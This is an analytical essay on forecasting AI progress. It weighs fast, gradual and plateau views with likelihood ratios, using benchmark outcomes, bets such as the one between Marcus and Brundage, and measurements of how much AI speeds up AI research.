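A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, compares many more forecasters. Around the end of 2024, the website asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, recruiting them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers of 421 respondents. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still responding, which raised some of the starting scores.

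| Question | Value at the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts set the baseline of 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real problems in Python software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
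| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified, and too low for OSWorld and Cybench. The FrontierMath result was partly luck, because forecasts made before o3 had a median about 30% below the eventual score and those made after it had a median about 10% above, so the errors partly cancelled. The grading was also rough, since the RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the seven problems and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year.

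Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On the five benchmarks, an average of about 81% of the ranges contained it, so as a group respondents judged their uncertainty well. For revenue, only 58% did. One cause was an outdated starting figure, since OpenAI's part of the $4.7 billion dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct total at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, which is the upper end of the growth many respondents were extrapolating, gives only $19.2 billion. The respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else, yet they expected about half the actual revenue.

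Epoch AI also compared respondents by when they expected human-level AI, which the survey defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On the benchmark questions, where higher scores are better, people who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 and people who expected it later averaged +0.059. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39). The gap was also tiny compared with the differences between individuals, whose scores on the leaderboard ran from around −6 to 2.

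This is useful evidence that respondents with shorter timelines did not forecast benchmarks better in 2025, but it doesn't test the fast view against the gradual one. Half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so about four in five of the "later" group still expected it by 2040. Few respondents can have held anything like Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Everyone also forecast the same five benchmarks. With thousands more respondents, the groups' average scores would have been more precise, but there would still have been only five results to forecast, and Epoch AI notes that scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together.

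### Why timelines differ when benchmark forecasts agree

Someone who forecasts human-level AI from benchmarks has to estimate when models will reach a certain score and how far models with that score will be from being able to replace people. Forecasters who agree about when models will reach the score can still disagree by decades about what comes after it. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Their disagreement is largely about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

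Suppose both sides are 90% sure that models will master a certain coding benchmark in 2027. One side thinks AI will then automate AI research within three years, and the other thinks it will take another thirty. If models master the benchmark that year, both sides will have forecast it correctly, and neither will have a reason to move towards the other's view.

The survey respondents only roughly agreed, since those who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. These higher forecasts were not clearly more accurate, probably because progress was faster than the median forecast on some benchmarks and slower on SWE-bench Verified.

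Fast and gradual forecasters also interpret the same scores differently. In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure the ability they seem to measure. A model that fixes isolated software problems better than any human might still be unable to do a software engineer's job. AI 2027 acknowledges this gap but considers it smaller, and treats RE-Bench as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Epoch AI is more cautious about RE-Bench because the benchmark's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

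AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 side's main reply to the gradual view, argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, that progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. None of these six points of dispute is a forecast of benchmark scores. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish points out that the AI 2027 scenario also includes a way around slow adoption. In the scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones that remove some of the obstacles on which the gradual view relies.

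### GPT-5 and the gradual view

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor drew the logical conclusion from the agreement about capabilities. They wrote in AI as Normal Technology that neither disappointment with the model nor a new breakthrough should sway readers, and they doubted the judgement of people whose picture of AI's future could change because of a single product. They saw GPT-5 as something of a success because it automatically chose a suitable model for each request. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day, and the automatic choice greatly increased that share.

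The statement is consistent if the gradual side actually expects capabilities to grow as fast as the fast side does. If both sides give an 80% chance to a strong new model, the likelihood ratio is 1 whether the model turns out strong or weak. But the ratio can differ from 1 if the gradual side merely has no opinion about capabilities. Suppose it gave even odds to a strong or a weak model, while the fast side gave 80% to a strong one. Dividing the fast side's probability by the gradual side's gives 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, for a weak model and 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, for a strong one. Readers would then have good reason to move towards the gradual view after a weak model and away from it after a strong one, even though the gradual side had predicted neither.

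The joint essay supports the first interpretation, since its authors who expect gradual progress thought AI could almost completely master current benchmarks within two or three years. On that basis, they were roughly right about GPT-5. They also argued against their own interest by turning away readers who had come to agree with them because of the disappointment.

Critics can reply that evidence cannot count against the position. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "almost tautological" for readers who share their understanding of how technology affects society, and describe it as a very weak claim. A tautology is true whatever happens, so no event can support it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly complains that the original essay claims to state a worldview rather than defend a proposition, but then defends propositions anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that each side has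 grown more certain as evidence about the speed of adoption has accumulated, which suggests that both can fit the same data into their worldviews.

The criticism is fair when applied to the weakest form of the thesis, which says only that a long causal chain separates a new capability from its effects on society. It is less fair when applied to the forecasts that go with the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would defeat their view, and they expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. They have also predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events, which anyone can test. And they planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for evaluating AI agents, into a warning system that would detect when agents become capable enough to transform a field. Once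 agents reach that level, how quickly the field changes would be evidence for or against the gradual view.

Until then, if benchmark results can't count against the gradual view, its supporters can't cite them as evidence for it either, whether models disappoint or improve as the joint essay predicted.

### What the shared hits count against

The predictions that the fast and gradual views both got right are better evidence against the plateau view. During 2025, the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 24%, which o3 had already reached, to about 41%. The best score on RE-Bench rose from about 0.6 to above the human baseline. Such gains would have been unlikely if current methods were close to their limits, as the plateau view held.

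Suppose a reader has credences of 20% in the fast view, 50% in the gradual view and 30% in the plateau view. Because benchmark scores rise together, she treats the year's gains as a single outcome. She gives that outcome a probability of 90% under the fast and gradual views and 30% under the plateau view. After she sees the gains, her credences are 25%, 62.5% and 12.5%. Supporters of the fast view can correctly say that the results made their view more probable, but the gradual view gained in the same proportion, so the odds between the two are still 2 to 5.

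A defender of the plateau view might object that 0.3 is too low. Someone who thinks that neural networks can't reason reliably might still expect them to do well on tests that resemble their training data, and could cite the bungled tasks of 2025 as confirmation. If the benchmark gains had a probability of 0.6 under this version of the view, the ratio against it would be 1.5 instead of 3. Agents that work unaided for long periods would be harder to reconcile with this version, and even Narayanan and Kapoor now acknowledge that agents can do this on some tasks.

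### How far the shared predictions move the odds

The comparison between the fast and gradual views on these predictions depends mainly on what the gradual view implied about benchmarks. If the gains of 2025 were as likely under the gradual view as under the fast view, the ratio for those gains is 1. If half of the gradual view's credence belongs to a version with slow technical progress, the gains might have had a probability of about 0.68 under the gradual view, compared with 0.9 under the fast view, which gives a ratio of about 1.3. The ratio is between 0.9 and 1 for the forecast of unreliable agents and exactly 1 for the description of model training.

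Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a likelihood ratio between about 0.9 and 1.3. A reader who began with 20% credence in the fast view and 80% in the gradual view would end with between 18% and 25% in the fast view. If she counted the five benchmarks as two independent results, the highest likelihood ratio would rise to about 1.8, and her highest credence in the fast view to 31%.

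## Forecasts that something will not happen by a given date

Sceptics of fast progress can point to successful forecasts that the shared predictions leave out. These are not-by-date forecasts, which say that an event will not have happened by a stated date. For example, every year some people announce that AGI will arrive within a year or two, and others reply that it won't. Most not-by-date forecasts come true, because most events don't happen in any given year. A correct one can be anything from negligible to strong evidence of the forecaster's judgment.

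### What a correct negative is worth

Let F(t) be the probability, under the rival view, that the event happens by date t. Suppose date t passes without the event happening.

1. On the rival view, this outcome had a probability of 1 − F(t).
2. On the forecaster's own view, it had a probability of 1 − e, where e is the small chance that the forecaster allowed for being wrong.
3. The likelihood ratio of the forecaster's view to the rival view is therefore (1 − e)/(1 − F(t)).
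4. If e is close to zero, the ratio is about 1/(1 − F(t)).

In the table, the fast view is the rival and a reader starts with a credence of 20% in it. The last column assumes that the forecaster allowed a 1% chance of the event. (Ratios in this section favour the sceptic when they are above 1, unless the text says otherwise.)

| F(t), the rival's probability | Ratio for the sceptic if the event does not happen | Reader's credence in the fast view afterwards | Ratio for the rival if the event happens |
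|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 19% | 5 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 17% | 20 |
| 50% | 2 | 11% | 50 |
| 80% | 5 | 5% | 80 |

A sceptic's own confidence has little effect on the credit for being right. If the rival gave the event a 50% chance, a sceptic who was 99% sure it would not happen earns a ratio of 1.98, and one who was 90% sure earns 1.8. The credit depends mostly on the probability the rival gave the event, so it varies from rival to rival. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human "probably around the end of next year" (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). If "probably" meant 60%, the absence of such an AI by the end of 2025 counted against Musk by a ratio of 2.5. It counted very little against the AI 2027 forecasters, whose medians were 2028 or later.

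### The same forecast repeated every year

A sceptic who forecasts no AGI by the end of 2025, and then no AGI by the end of 2026, has made two forecasts, but the second implies the first. The correct ratio after two years is therefore 1/(1 − F(2026)), and multiplying it by the ratio for 2025 would count the first year twice.

Suppose that before any of the dates had passed, a rival forecaster gave the event a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028.

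| End of year | F(t) | Correct ratio so far | Factor that the year itself added | Ratio if each forecast counts in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2026 | 20% | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.3 |
| 2027 | 50% | 2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2028 | 80% | 5 | 2.5 | 13 |

Counting every forecast in full nearly triples the sceptic's likelihood ratio by 2028. But even the correct ratio will strongly favour the sceptic if the years keep passing without the event. Most of that support comes from the later years, to which this rival had assigned the most probability.

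If a rival forecaster gives the event a low, steady chance each year, evidence against them accumulates slowly. In a 2025 discussion of timelines, a commenter quoted Kokotajlo as suggesting about an 8% chance per year of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. If such a breakthrough were the only route to superhuman coders, ten years without one would give a likelihood ratio of only 2.3 against that estimate.

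Rivals who keep moving their date are a different case, because each new date is a new forecast. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. If a rival gives the event a 60% chance every year and it does not happen, the rival loses by a factor of 2.5 after one year, about 6 after two and about 16 after three. Multiplying the yearly factors is correct here because the rival made each forecast knowing that the earlier ones had failed.

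### Gary Marcus's predictions for 2025 and 2026

Marcus, who holds the plateau view, publishes a list of predictions each New Year. In *Review of past predictions*, he made 25 for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct.

Nine of the seventeen forecasts are that something will "continue". Hallucinations, reasoning errors and copyright lawsuits would continue, US regulation would stay weak, and driverless cars would stay limited to a few cities. The fast view did not imply that any of this would end in 2025, so these hits have ratios close to 1.

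Metaculus turned part of the list into questions, which gives some idea of what other people expected. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* put the chance that AI would replace less than 10% of the global workforce that year at 99.9%, so Marcus gets a ratio of 1.001 for predicting this. It gave AGI in 2025 a 4% chance, so he gets 1.04 for predicting that it would not arrive. The year was nearly over by then, and forecasters may have given AGI a higher chance in January, but even 10% would make the ratio only 1.11.

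Marcus's riskiest prediction was that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025, by which he meant a huge advance in every area as judged by community consensus. Metaculus forecasters gave such a model a 75% chance, so a confident and correct denial would have scored a ratio of 4. Marcus listed the prediction under low confidence and wrote only that there "could" be no such model. If he meant even odds, a correct prediction would have scored 2. OpenAI did release a model called GPT-5, which Marcus found underwhelming, but nobody measured the consensus, so what could have been the best test of his judgement has no clear result.

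Marcus made another high-confidence prediction about ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose for a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. The tasks range from following the plot of an unseen film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. For 2025, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* marks the prediction as correct and adds that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task.

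The bet shows how much the credit for a correct negative forecast depends on the forecast it is compared with. Brundage staked $20,000 against $2,000, which would normally make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning, and a loss at that probability would count against his view by 11 to 1. But both men promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, and the bet only decides who picks the charity, so the odds are weaker evidence of what Brundage believed. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. Compared with that forecast, a win for Marcus would count in his favor by only 1.2 to 1.

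The tasks are also an imperfect test of the fast view. Three of them require AI to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre science, with little or no human involvement. Brundage cannot win on the other seven alone, so AI would have to manage at least one of these three. AI could conceivably automate most AI research without being able to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

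In September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks solved still looked to be "approximately zero". The judges have not ruled, and some tasks look closer to being solved than he suggested. In August, Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence that an Anthropic model had finished the game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, and that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with formal proof checkers confirming the results. The bet's tasks in these areas are harder. One requires mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours at most, and another requires translating proofs from twenty papers in different areas of mathematics into checkable form without any failures.

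Marcus's list of forecasts for 2026 starts with no AGI in 2026 or 2027, which he calls a holdover from the year before. He doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. If he was right, F was low and the forecast can't justify much added trust. He also expected household humanoid robots to remain mostly demonstrations. That appears to be holding, since the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus in September that no deployed humanoid came close to 1% of a person's productivity. But the fast view is mainly about research done on computers and doesn't depend on robots in 2026.

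None of these successes favours the plateau view over the gradual view. Narayanan and Kapoor also gave AGI in 2025 almost no chance, so the likelihood ratio between their view and Marcus's is 1.

### "My AI Predictions for 2027"

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Lunt (2025) responds to the AI 2027 scenario with about twenty predictions for the end of 2027. Lunt, a programmer, expects large language models to plateau because they are good at recall and step-by-step processing but bad at what he calls deep thinking, which means unconsciously forming useful new connections.

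In a reply to Lunt, Lifland agreed with most of the list as a median forecast and said the scenario had been at roughly his 80th percentile for speed. He therefore gave about a 20% chance to progress at least that fast. If the scenario's main events have not happened by the end of 2027, the ratio against his original forecast will be about 1.25.

The exposure ratings below are rough judgements of how likely a different outcome was under the fast view. Some items are much more exposed than others.

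| Lunt's forecast for the end of 2027 | Exposure | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is still in the future | Low | Holding |
| AI has not fully automated AI research | Low when written | Holding |
| Useful humanoid robots do not emerge | Low | Holding |
| AI makes no important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Medium | Disputed |
| People broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing | High | Probably failing |
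| AI does not substantially speed up software projects | High | Under strain |

One of Lunt's readers warned that the plateau forecast would probably be both true and false, because plenty of people will complain about a plateau in any year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, calls technical progress "a story of wonder and speed".

Lunt estimated that AI raised his own productivity by less than 25% and thought that programmers who claimed more were mostly mistaken. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). But the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster a project gets finished. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes this point about an earlier period, when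 AI probably wrote most of Anthropic's code but staff reported being only 20% to 40% faster. Lunt also predicted that no one would make a game of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027. By August 2026 people were selling simple story games made almost entirely with AI, Planned Obsolescence reports, but AI had not produced a really good text adventure from a short prompt.

The two sides disagree much more about later dates. Kokotajlo told Lunt that superhuman coders would probably arrive within about five years, and that his colleagues would say ten. Lunt doubted that superhuman coders would arrive before 2037. If there are none by the end of 2030, the ratio against Kokotajlo's forecast will be about 2.

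Lunt's predictions for 2027 have also become riskier since the post appeared. If AI can't replace a company's research staff by the end of 2027, the ratio against the AI Futures forecasters' newest dates will be at least 2. Sceptics couldn't count all of this in their favour, because the rapid progress that led the forecasters to change their dates was evidence for the fast view.

### What a failed negative costs

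Suppose a sceptic gives an event a 1% chance of happening by a given date and the fast view gives it 5%. If the event happens, the evidence favours the fast view by 5 to 1, and a reader who gave that view a 20% chance of being right should move to 56%. The reader would return to 20% only after 39 other independent events, with the same two forecasts, failed to happen by their dates.

Sceptics who predict that AI will not achieve a specific feat by a near date risk being proved wrong and gain little if they are right. Forecasters who gave AI little chance of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, for example, were wrong. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered an even-odds bet that no more than one of several listed feats, such as a training run on hardware worth $1 billion, would happen by January 2026. By February 2025, the market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer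 AI timelines* put their chance of winning at 8%.

Cotra's forecasts show how quickly a prediction that AI will not do a specific task can fail. In January 2026 she named ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each of the others. By mid-August, AI had finished a Pokémon game, solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad and probably made a passable visual novel, all tasks from the 80% group. Of the other two in that group, a short film looked close and a child's birthday party was unclear. Of the five harder tasks, only the mathematics paper came close, and whether it counted was ambiguous. A January prediction that AI would not solve the hardest Olympiad problem would have been wrong by July, though the same prediction about organising a wedding for 100 guests would still be right. Cotra estimated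 in Planned Obsolescence that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

### Undated and dated claims on the fast side

When a claim has no date, the formula gives its opponents no credit. If someone says that superintelligence will come eventually, F(t) need not be high for any particular year, so a year that passes without superintelligence can't count much against the claim. Very wide ranges have nearly the same effect. Taylor quotes one forecaster who expected runaway AI progress in "probably another 1-15 years", and another who expects the next major advance in method in 5 to 25 years but adds that nobody knows. These may be honest statements of uncertainty, but the forecasters can't build a track record from them for decades.

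The gradual side has also made an undated claim. In a July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called his framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improving AI. Years without a discontinuity can't refute this claim, and a discontinuity would only end the period it covers. Narayanan and Kapoor took more risk of being proved wrong with their concession about strong AGI within a decade.

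By contrast, Anthropic told the White House's science office in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. Redwood Research also found weaker versions of this forecast. Anthropic's actual submission to the office said that such systems "could emerge" by then, and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

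How much the outcome should shift trust depends on what probability Anthropic's wording meant. The Redwood analyst assumed that it meant about 50%, and put his own probability at about 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the likelihood ratio in the analyst's favour is 0.94/0.5, or about 1.9. If Anthropic meant only 25%, that ratio falls to 0.94/0.75, or about 1.25. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the ratio in Anthropic's favour is about 8 if it meant 50% and about 4 if it meant 25%.

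Redwood Research also proposed treating the claim as having failed if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, other scientific research that people can do remotely, or most remote office jobs. To allow earlier checks, the analyst worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. On that path, AI would usually complete a day of an engineer's work by March 2026, two weeks' work by June and many months' work by September, and would fully automate research engineering by December.

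Progress in early 2026 was closer to this path than the analyst had expected. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, and the analyst halved its figures to estimate performance on real work inside an AI company. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra's post of March 2026, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, which halves to about 6 hours, not far short of a working day. But the later milestones were much harder to reach, and in November the AI Futures forecasters still expected human research staff to be replaced in 2027.

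In March 2025, Amodei also said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor marks as false in the relevant sense. Observer reports that in January 2026 he said AI was six to twelve months from handling most software engineering from start to finish, a window that ends in January 2027.

Most of the bold forecasts for 2025 that Taylor graded were wrong. One gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous unsolved maths problems. That didn't happen, which counts against the forecaster by a factor of about 2.5. Taylor warns of a selection effect, since people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI. A sceptic can get a high ratio by being compared with the boldest of these forecasters, but that ratio applies only to people who shared the same expectations.

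### Vague thresholds

Some negative forecasts are safe because nobody can say exactly what would refute them. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman says he is 70% to 80% of the way to believing AGI is here. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang says it has already arrived, but he means an agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He gives 100,000 such agents no chance of building a company like Nvidia. The forecast "no AGI in 2026" is false by Huang's definition but true by Marcus's. When Marcus made his prediction for 2025, he added that people would keep trying to weaken the definition, which protected his forecast against claims like Huang's.

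"Reliable" is just as flexible. Marcus predicted that AI agents in 2025 would be "far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses. Newport's *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* supports him with the example of an OpenAI agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Later tests did not settle whether Marcus was right. MIT researchers gave more than 11,000 job tasks to 41 language models and asked people with experience in each field whether a manager would accept the results unedited. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) reports that they found AI had become more reliable for many types of work but still fell short on some. On a harder benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, agents completed about one task in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. A critic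 can call AI unreliable based on either result, and could probably do the same if it succeeded nine times in ten.

Vague wording also makes a correct negative forecast weaker evidence. Suppose the fast view gives a 60% chance that agents will do most tasks to a manager's satisfaction by a certain date, but only a 10% chance that a determined critic will agree to call them reliable. If the sceptic denies the first claim and is right, the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour is 2.5. If the sceptic correctly predicts only that agents won't be "reliable", it is 1.1. The bet between Marcus and Brundage is more precise. It names judges, allows about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, and requires obituaries of the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*.

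### Comparing forecasters with a no-change forecast

One reader told Lunt that almost everything on the list was already true. Lunt answered that it would be strange to predict that AI can't do something it can already do. That is fair, but it also means someone with no theory of AI could have got most of the list right by predicting that nothing would change.

A scorer can correct for this by giving the same questions to an imaginary forecaster who always puts, say, 95% on no change. The corrected score is the imaginary forecaster's log penalty minus the real forecaster's, so a positive number means the real forecaster did better.

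Suppose a sceptic gives 99% to no change on ten independent questions, and nothing changes. The corrected score is 10 × ln(0.99/0.95), or 0.41, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.5. Another forecaster gives a 60% chance to a single change that then happens, and scores ln(0.6/0.05), or 2.5, a ratio of 12. That one hit scores six times as much on the log scale as the sceptic's ten combined. If the change doesn't happen, the same 60% forecast scores ln(0.4/0.95), or −0.86, so three such false alarms would more than cancel the hit.

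Marcus's sixteen correct forecasts out of seventeen would count for very little when compared with a forecaster who always predicts no change, because that forecaster would have matched nearly all of them. His forecasts of change are more informative, but they have been less accurate. He thought 2025 could well be the year when the valuations of major AI companies began to fall, but at the end of the year he acknowledged that they might still rise first.

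For quantities that rise every year, such as benchmark scores, the imaginary forecaster used as a baseline should extend the trend rather than predict no change. Otherwise anyone who predicts higher scores will look skilled.

### The ratio by the end of 2026

By autumn 2026, AI had not automated AI research. Even the AI 2027 scenario did not place this before 2027, and Lifland gave only about a 20% chance to progress at least that fast. The fast view's probability of automation by the end of 2026 (F) was therefore probably between 5% and 10%. If AI research is still not automated when the year ends, the ratio for this one nested negative is 1.05 to 1.11.

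Negative forecasts about outcomes with partly separate causes, such as the slow replacement of office workers and the Marcus–Brundage tasks, might multiply the likelihood ratio by up to about 1.1. With them included, the ratio is between 1.05 and 1.25 in favour of the gradual view, which would lower a reader's credence in the fast view from 20% to between 17% and 19%. The ratio is at least 2 against the view that AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2026.

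This range excludes Lunt's exposed forecasts because they aren't due until the end of 2027, but one of them could easily outweigh it. If a substantial speed-up of software projects had a 10% chance on Lunt's view and a 60% chance on the fast view, seeing one would favour the fast view by 6 to 1.

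## Results on which the two sides expected different things

A large speed-up of software work would do more than embarrass sceptics such as Lunt. It would also be evidence about the feedback loop on which the fast view depends. Participants in the July 2025 workshop found no strongly held disagreement about the near term, but the two sides' published statements still imply different probabilities for a few results. These concern how much AI accelerates AI research, whether it can out-forecast and out-persuade trained people, whether it can run errands unaided, and how its revenue and its user base grow. (Ratios in this section are the fast view's probability divided by the gradual view's, so a ratio above 1 favours the fast view. The probabilities given to the two views are again illustrations.)

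### How much AI speeds up AI research

Lifland and Kokotajlo recall that the AI 2027 scenario predicted AI R&D uplift would reach 1.9 by the end of 2026. This figure covers all software research, including choosing and running experiments, not just writing code.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave no number. They wrote in a later guide to their essay, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that they had explained in the essay why the field was "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself. They added that they had since come to think many more fundamental research problems remained than they had realised. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, from April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan imagined that outsiders could see inside the AI companies, including the companies' own randomised trials of staff productivity. Cotra asked what he would think if they saw AI systems rapidly gaining authority, working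 at the level of a team lead, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. Narayanan answered that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. A high productivity uplift in the trials would be only part of the evidence she described.

METR ran the best-known experiment on whether AI speeds up software developers. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

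A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures correspond to speed-ups of about 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include zero effect.

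METR distrusts both figures and thinks they are probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

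Leaving tasks out of a trial can change the estimated speedup a lot. Suppose a third of a developer's normal working hours go to tasks that never enter the trial, and AI makes those tasks five times as fast. If AI makes the remaining tasks only 1.04 times as fast, the developer's work as a whole is about 1.4 times as fast.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Surveys give higher numbers. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed by the company in late 2025 reported a 50% gain in productivity. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff with a median coding uplift of 2, and by April 2026 the average answer in an internal survey had reached 4. Outside the company, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, the median answer was that AI had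 raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the measure, but there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

One reason is that people are bad at guessing how long a task would have taken without AI. Developers in the first trial overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average, and many believed AI was helping when it was slowing them down. Another reason is that Anthropic's staff work for the company that sells the tool.

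Time savings can also overstate the value gained from AI. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand, but that the researcher might never have built without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that AI cut the time for assisted tasks by factors of about 1.5 to 13 for seven of METR's technical staff, but the analyst believed their true productivity gain was substantially lower.

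Amdahl's law limits how much faster coding can speed up research. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI doubles its speed, the project is finished only 1.25 times as fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo make a similar allowance because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

Self-reports may be more useful for measuring growth. If staff always exaggerate their gain by the same factor, the exaggeration doesn't affect how quickly the reported gain grows. Average answers at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain over working without AI went from 0.25 to 3, more than three doublings. The AI Futures forecasters rely on this argument. The argument fails if the exaggeration is growing, which is quite possible because people who haven't coded without AI for a year have less and less to compare it with.

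In August 2026 Kokotajlo put coding uplift at about 2 and thought the gain (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months. He guessed that uplift would have to reach about 20 for the Automated Coder. On those numbers the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. If the true uplift was 1.2, the gain has to grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes about 33 months. No survey could detect that error, which would move the forecast by about a year.

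Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of progress. This counts against the fast view less than it seems to, because even AI 2027 puts uplift at only 1.9 three months later. Overall uplift was still probably below the scenario's path. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it as behind pace, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025.

None of these measurements matches the original wording, which covers all software research at the leading company. METR studied coding by open-source developers, and the surveys record opinions. Lifland had considered the scenario faster than about 80% of the outcomes he expected, so a shortfall in uplift had a probability of perhaps 0.6 to 0.8 on the fast view, against 0.9 on the gradual view. The ratio of the fast view's probability to the gradual view's is therefore between 0.67 and 0.89. But AI also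 went from slowing some developers down to probably speeding them up within a year. If this had a probability of 0.95 on the fast view and between 0.65 and 0.9 on the gradual view, the ratio is between about 1.06 and 1.46. Multiplying the two ratios gives a range from 0.7 to 1.3.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think human performance at both tasks is already close to the best possible, unlike in chess, where massive computation gives machines a decisive advantage.

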